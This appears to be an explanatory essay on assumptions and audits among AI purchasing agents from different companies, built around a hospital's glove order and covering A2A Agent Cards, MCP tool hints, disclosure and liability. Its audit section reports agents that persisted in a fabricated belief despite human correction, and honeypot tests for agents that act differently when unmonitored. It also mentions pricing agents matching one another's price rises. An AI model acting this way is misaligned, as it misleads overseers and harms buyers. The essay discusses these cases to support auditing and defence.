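| The contract starts in a permitted state, and the Airlock's own actions keep it there. | The agent starts work when the budget is already overspent. |
| The Airlock runs as designed. | The amount changes after the proof check and before the payment. |
| The records continue to match the world. | The records show £1,990, but the bank charged £2,010 with fees. |
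| The contract's clauses provide the protection that the parties want. | The agent stays within budget but buys gloves of the wrong size. |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock. | The agent also has the number of a hospital credit card. |

Better mathematics can't settle all of these. The paper proposes four ways to deal with each one: prove it from more basic conditions, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk through tests or monitoring, or openly accept the risk. The bank might take responsibility for accepting payments only from the Airlock, but only the hospital can decide whether it has asked for the right thing. The paper's example of asking for the wrong thing is a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match.

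The proof also mainly covers safety. If the agent can't find a proof in time, nothing happens, so the hospital keeps its money but gets no gloves. A deadline is an exception, because the Airlock can end the contract and start a refund without the agent's help. The paper reports no results from practical use, but it lists what a trial should measure, including how often agents find proofs in time and whether they complete useful work at an acceptable cost.

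### Choosing a response

Once an assumption fails, somebody has to decide what to do next. Suppose it is Wednesday evening and no van has come. The seller's contract no longer requires delivery, but the hospital still needs gloves by noon on Friday.

**Stopping** is the simplest response. It works well for payments, since the hospital loses little by paying a day late, but badly for the gloves, because the hospital runs out if the buyer's agent only stops.

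**Falling back** means switching to a plan that doesn't need the failed assumption, such as ordering from another supplier. The agent must switch early enough for the new plan to work. If the other supplier needs 24 hours, the agent has to order by noon on Thursday to meet the original deadline of noon on Friday. The monitor should therefore watch for the missed collection as well as the missed delivery.

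A fallback can also break conditions that the original plan met. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studies agents whose actions must pass several checks, some of which can correct an action instead of blocking it. Suppose the buyer's agent has recorded a price of £5 a box, so 200 boxes cost £1,000. One check approves the order as within the £2,000 budget. Another then corrects the price to £12, which raises the total to £2,400 and puts the order over budget. Besanson therefore recommends repeating every check on the corrected action before it runs.

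The sequence of corrections matters as well. Suppose the budget check can reduce an order to fit the budget. If the price correction comes first, the budget check reduces the order to 166 boxes for £1,992. If the budget check comes first, it uses a cost of £1,000 and changes nothing, and the price correction then takes the order over budget. The two sequences gave different results in 86 of 243 tested combinations of prices, quantities and budgets. The test used artificial cases and no language models, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real systems.

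**Renegotiating** keeps the same partners but replaces their old commitment with a new one. For example, the seller's agent could offer half the boxes on Friday and half on Monday. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested a program that checks and repairs messages between negotiating agents before delivering them. With a fixed negotiation protocol, two agents reached agreement in all trials, up from about 97 per cent with one model and 93 per cent with another. A separate task, dividing goods among three parties, succeeded only 4.2 per cent of the time, and they report it as a failed experiment. The glove purchase also has three parties, and a new delivery date helps the hospital only if the carrier agrees to it too.

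**Asking a person** is the best choice when the decision depends on something no agent knows, such as whether a ward can manage with fewer gloves until Monday. The person needs to know which assumption failed, what the agent has already done and how much time is left. Asking also stops the agent until someone answers, so the hospital should decide in advance what the agent does if nobody replies by noon on Thursday.

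## Documenting assumptions and auditing them across organisations

If no van has arrived by Wednesday evening, whoever decides what to do next will want to know what the hospital was relying on and who can fix the problem. It helps to have this written down beforehand. A usable record of an assumption has eight entries. The table gives two records for the glove purchase, with invented details.

| Entry | Record 1: acknowledgement | Record 2: delivery report |
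|---|---|---|
| Who relies on it | The buyer's agent | The buyer's agent |
| About whom | The seller's agent, version 3.2 | The carrier's agent, version 1.8 |
| Exact condition | An acknowledgement arrives within two minutes of each acceptance. | The carrier's agent reports a delivery only after the loading bay has received every box in the order. |
| Evidence | In 500 logged purchases, the slowest acknowledgement took 60 seconds. In tests with a simulated seller, the buyer's agent ordered twice whenever the delay passed two minutes. | Staff compared 60 reports with the loading bay's log in September and found none false. |
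| How it is checked | A timer starts when the acceptance leaves the hospital. | A program compares each report with the log before any payment. |
| Owner | The hospital's purchasing manager | The hospital's accounts manager |
| What makes it lapse | A new seller, or a new model or prompt for either agent | A new carrier, a new model or prompt for its agent, or a change in how drivers scan boxes |
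| What happens if it fails | The hospital blocks any second order and phones the seller. | The hospital holds the payment and asks the carrier for a corrected report. |

In the first record, the log suggests that the condition is usually true, and the tests show that the buyer's agent depends on it.

The evidence in the second record is weaker than it looks. If 5 per cent of the carrier's reports were false, a random sample of 60 would have only a 4.6 per cent chance of containing no false reports, so a rate that high is unlikely. But if 1 per cent were false, the chance would be 55 per cent. The hospital therefore still needs to compare every report with the log.

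Both owners work for the hospital, even though only the seller and the carrier can change how their agents behave. The hospital loses money if either assumption fails, so it has the most reason to keep the records up to date. Each record should also state when it lapses, because the facts in it can change, as the data format on Parnas's napkin did.

### Missing information and parts without a car

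Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021), of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, studied what happens when people build systems without such records. For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, they interviewed and surveyed people who worked on software with machine-learning components. Data scientists train the model, software engineers build it into a larger program, and operations staff run the result. Mismatches arose when one group made wrong assumptions about another's work. The largest share, 36 per cent, concerned the trained model. For example, engineers might receive a model without test cases or a description of the data it expects.

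The study proposes machine-readable descriptions of components, so that a program can compare what one component supplies with what another needs. Interviews can show which mismatches people remember, but not how often mismatches cause a system to fail. The participants could also usually ask colleagues for missing information, which is harder when the person to ask works for a supplier.

The car industry has a more formal method. The maker of a braking chip may design it before any carmaker has chosen it, so it can't know what the rest of the vehicle will do. ISO 26262, the industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The chip's maker writes down what it assumes about the vehicle and passes these "assumptions of use" to the carmaker. For example, it might assume that the vehicle reacts within 10 milliseconds when the chip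 signals a fault. The carmaker must check whether each assumption is true of its own design. If one isn't, someone has to change the vehicle or the chip, or show that the difference is safe.

Developers also build many agents before they know which partners those agents will have, so a seller could publish a similar list. For the seller's agent that ships goods every time it receives an order message, the list would include "send at most one message per order number". The car industry has the advantage that the carmaker assembles the whole vehicle and is responsible for it. No company has that role in the glove purchase, so each company would have to check the others' lists against its own agent.

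### What an Agent Card contains

The closest thing agents now have to a published record is the Agent Card, a file that describes an agent to anyone who might send it work. It is part of A2A, a standard for exchanging tasks that Google released in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the final text of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. The project says in *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) that more than 150 organisations support it.

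A2A treats every agent as opaque. A caller can see another agent's card, the state of the task and the results, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The card therefore has to supply much of what the caller knows in advance. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines 14 fields for the card, and Google Cloud's developer reference, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, lists the same ones.

| Fields | What a caller learns |
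|---|---|
| name, description, documentationUrl, iconUrl | What the agent is called and, in ordinary language, what it is for |
| provider, signatures | Which organisation offers the agent, and whether anyone has altered the card since its signing |
| version | Which version of the agent the card describes |
| supportedInterfaces | Where to send messages, in which technical format and under which version of A2A |
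| securitySchemes, securityRequirements | How the caller must identify itself |
| capabilities | Whether the agent can send updates during a task, and which extensions to A2A it supports |
| defaultInputModes, defaultOutputModes | Which types of data it accepts and returns, such as plain text or images |
| skills | Which kinds of work it is "likely to succeed at" |

Eight of these fields are compulsory. The provider and signature fields are optional, so a valid card need not name the company behind the agent. A signature shows only who issued the card and that nobody has changed it since, so a company can sign a card that exaggerates what its agent can do.

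A caller can rely on some fields more than others. The capabilities field is fairly strict, because an agent whose card doesn't offer notifications must answer a request for them with a specific error. The skills field is mostly free text. Ghumare points out that other agents read it when deciding where to send work, and compares its examples to "product copy". The specification's sample card is for a route planner that accounts for live traffic, but it doesn't include the accuracy of the planner's travel times or the source of its traffic data.

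### Assumptions with no field

Suppose the seller's card lists a skill called "medical glove orders" and accepts JSON, a common format for structured data. The hospital knows how to format its order, but not whether "quantity: 200" means boxes or single gloves. The card has no fields for how quickly the agent replies, how long a quote stays open, what the agent does with a duplicate order, or how often it succeeds. The developer could put all this in the description, but a program could not reliably compare descriptions from different companies.

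The card also has no field for the agent's underlying model or data sources. The hospital cannot tell from the seller's and carrier's cards whether their agents share a model, so it cannot judge whether the agents' errors are likely to coincide.

Only an agent that receives tasks has to publish a card, so the hospital's agent needs none if it only sends requests. The seller can require that agent to identify itself, but has no card to check for how much it may spend. In contract terms, a card also describes only part of an agent's guarantee and very little of its assumptions, because it has no set place for what the agent needs from its callers apart from security, data types and any compulsory extensions.

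Companies could fill these gaps without changing A2A. An agent can declare an extension on its card, with its own parameters, and mark it as required, so that callers must understand and comply with it. The three companies could define an extension that carries assumption records, but it would help a new supplier only if many companies used the same definition, much as IEEE 2846 aims to give carmakers a common list of assumptions.

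The specification does document some assumptions about A2A itself. For example, a notification may arrive twice, so the receiver should be able to handle duplicates, such as a second delivery report for the same order. A request to cancel a task may fail, and callers must not rely on messages to deliver critical information.

Defaults can cause trouble too. According to Ghumare, a request that doesn't specify an A2A version counts as version 0.3, not the latest. He also warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including his own, is now wrong about the details of individual fields.

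### Tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

Agents use a separate standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), to reach tools such as a stock database or a program that books vans. A tool's description can include four yes-or-no hints about whether the tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it deals with outside systems (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a developer leaves the hints out, the agent's software should assume by default that the tool can make destructive changes, that repeating a call is not safe, and that the tool reaches outside systems.

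The hint about repetition covers something an Agent Card leaves out. If the seller offered ordering as an MCP tool and marked it as safe to repeat, the buyer's agent could resend an order that got no reply without receiving 400 boxes. But the hints are not guaranteed to be accurate, and the software must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An earlier version of the standard, the Model Context Protocol (2025), applies the same warning to descriptions of what tools do, and requires the user's explicit consent before an agent uses any tool. The hints are therefore most useful to companies that already have another reason to trust each other. None of the four hints covers timing, price or the meaning of the data.

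### How an audit proceeds

The auditor first lists the assumptions, using sources such as the dependency map, the cards, the contracts and the logs. The auditor can also interview staff at each company separately and compare their answers. The list is likely to be long, so the auditor can start with the assumptions whose failure would do the most harm or go unnoticed for longest.

The auditor next needs to check that the evidence for each assumption concerns the current versions of the agents and can be traced to its source. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of a longer report, describes an experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The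 other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed and become corrupted, and kept trying to recover it even after people told them repeatedly that there had never been one. An auditor who counted how many agents believed in the list would have found strong agreement, even though there was no evidence that the list had existed.

Reputation scores need similar care because one operator can register several identities that vouch for one another, which is known as a Sybil attack. For example, ten good references for a new carrier are weak evidence if the same company wrote them all.

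The auditor then runs partner-swap tests on the agent. The auditor can draw useful cases from A2A's rules, such as a notification that arrives twice or a cancellation that fails. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes "honeypot" tests, in which evaluators tell agents that nobody is monitoring them and look for changes in behaviour. These tests matter for an audit because the other tests would be misleading if the agent behaved better under observation.

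After the tests, the auditor examines traces of real purchases. A2A keeps a history for each task, but it may be incomplete because the agent that does the work decides which messages to keep. The history may also omit anything sent before the task began, and a caller that loses its connection can miss updates. If the seller's agent lost an acknowledgement through its own fault, the seller's copy of the history might not show it. Each company should therefore keep a full log of what it sent and received, so that the auditor can compare the logs.

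Matching the logs also takes some preparation. The agent that receives a task normally creates its identifier, so the hospital's order to the seller and the seller's booking with the carrier would have different identifiers. A2A messages have room for extra data, so the companies could agree to include the order number in every message. Otherwise, the auditor would have to match thousands of orders to deliveries by time and quantity.

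Finally, the auditor repeats the relevant checks whenever a model, prompt, tool, data source or partner changes. Only records whose lapsing conditions have occurred need a new check, which keeps the work manageable. For instance, if the hospital rewrites its agent's prompt, the first record in the table lapses, but the second does not as long as payment still goes through the same comparison program.

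The hospital can schedule checks after its own changes, but it may not find out about the seller's. A card has a version number, but the specification has no separate field for a new model or prompt. Callers may also keep using a stored copy of the card for a while. The seller could agree to give notice of changes, and the hospital could run a few test purchases each day in case the seller forgets. The hospital would need to arrange these tests with the seller so that each one doesn't lead to a real delivery of 200 boxes.

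### What no single organisation can see

In August 2026 the Australian government published the full report behind that summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote it. Their earlier report covered groups of agents in environments that a single organisation governs. The new one also covers agents with different owners, and it divides multi-agent systems by how much governance the agents share.

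| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent. | A hospital's purchasing agent and its reviewer |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on shared rules. | The three companies in the glove purchase, if they sign an agreement |
| Open environment | No central authority exists, though agents may follow voluntary standards. | A buyer's agent that finds an unknown glove seller online |

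They start from the premise that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, so nobody can find every fault by examining one agent at a time. The hospital never sees the messages between the seller and the carrier. It could ask for copies, but some problems would not show up even in a complete record of its own purchases. If several sellers' agents have learned to match one another's price rises, each hospital sees only that gloves have become more expensive. Noticing the pattern requires data from many sellers.

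For each kind of failure, the report lists some possible controls and who could apply them, but it does not prescribe any controls or make policy recommendations. An organisation is supposed to weigh the controls against their cost and the likely harm. This is reasonable for a report that covers everything from help desks to online markets, but the hospital still has to decide how much checking is enough.

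The part most relevant to the glove purchase describes a shared agreement. The agreement would set conditions for taking part (such as duties to disclose information or test agents), standards that the agents must meet, and a way to settle disputes. The companies would also need shared infrastructure, which might include identity systems and monitoring across all the agents. For the glove purchase, the agreement could require each company to give two days' notice of a new model, offer a test version of its agent and keep its messages for a year.

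Sharing the monitoring data lets competing sellers see one another's prices, which may make it easier for them to keep prices high. A neutral body should therefore hold the data and report only suspicious patterns.

Without an agreement, the hospital can either restrict its agent to a narrow set of actions or let it deal only with agents that can prove they meet the same voluntary standards. The second option would let the agent use more suppliers, but it depends on registers and reputation systems that are not yet widely established.

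Reid and colleagues leave out failures in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules. An audit of the purchase needs to include them, because a carrier might promise notice of changes and then not give it. Reid and colleagues draw their evidence on current practice from interviews with selected companies in mid-2026. These companies rarely connected agents to one another by design, and they tightly limited agents that dealt with outsiders. The A2A project, in contrast, reports that companies already use its standard in supply chains and financial services. Both could be true, since a small set of interviews can miss early users and the project has good reason to advertise them.

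### How much companies should disclose

A seller has good reasons not to tell the hospital everything. Its agent's prompt might contain the lowest price the seller will accept, which a buyer could use in negotiation. The seller may have spent months testing models and data sources, and a competitor could copy its choices without repeating that work. Disclosure can also help attackers. If the hospital published that its agent pays as soon as a delivery report arrives, a thief would know which message to forge.

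However, secrecy offers only limited protection. Anyone who deals with an agent often enough can learn some of its rules, as Eisen did using only the two booksellers' prices. A determined thief may therefore find a weakness that the hospital keeps secret, while honest partners, who don't look for it, remain unaware.

Developers have voluntarily disclosed little. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents by academic researchers, found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23. These figures cover public documents, and business customers may receive more under confidentiality agreements. But most hospitals have less bargaining power than a large customer, so they may depend on what is public.

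The conflict is smaller than it seems, because a partner mostly needs to know the conditions for using an agent, not the reasons for them. For example, "Send one message per order number" reveals almost nothing about how the seller's agent works. Companies should disclose such conditions to every partner and give notice of changes. They can already do this through A2A, which lets an agent show a more detailed card to callers that have identified themselves. Companies can give prompts, test results and known weaknesses to an independent auditor who promises to keep them confidential.

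An auditor can also answer some questions without passing on the details. To check whether the seller's and carrier's agents are likely to make the same mistakes, the auditor could ask both companies which model they use and tell the hospital only whether the answers match. The hospital would have to trust the auditor, which has a reputation for discretion, rather than two companies with a commercial interest in the answer.

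### Standards and liability

NIST, the US standards agency, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. It began by requesting comment on how to secure agents and, in a concept paper, on how organisations should identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. These documents set no requirements. They could eventually help the seller confirm that an agent acts for the hospital, but they don't provide a format for recording what one agent assumes about another's behaviour.

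Without a settled standard, much depends on who is liable when an assumption fails. A common argument is that a company should be responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee. Reid and colleagues similarly hold that each agent should have an identifiable party responsible for its actions and for the limits on them. Penalties have no effect on the agent itself, which its owner can quickly delete and replace.

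A Canadian tribunal applied this reasoning to a simpler program in 2024. Air Canada's website chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about refunds, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. The case was a small claim by a consumer, so it is a weak guide to disputes between companies. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which also allows two programs to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms. A hospital in those states could not escape an order merely because nobody there had read it.

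On this view, the hospital bears the cost when the two-minute rule leads its agent to order twice, because the seller never promised a faster reply. The hospital might recover the money from the company that supplied its agent, but only if their contract covers such a fault. If the seller had agreed to the two-minute condition in writing, the hospital would have a claim against the seller instead.

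This gives companies a reason not to sign other companies' assumption records, since each signature could oblige them to keep doing something they now do only out of habit. The hospital may have to pay more for a guaranteed two-minute reply, or accept a slower one and change its agent, but either is better than learning that its assumption was wrong when a second invoice arrives.

Reid and colleagues note that behaviour can emerge from a group of agents without a single point of failure, as when two pricing rules that are harmless on their own push each other's prices up. Looking for a broken promise would not settle who pays for the resulting loss, so the companies need to agree in advance how to divide such losses. They could split them equally, or assign them to whichever company could have stopped the purchase at the lowest cost. The second rule gives that company a reason to keep watching,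 but the companies may disagree about which one it was.
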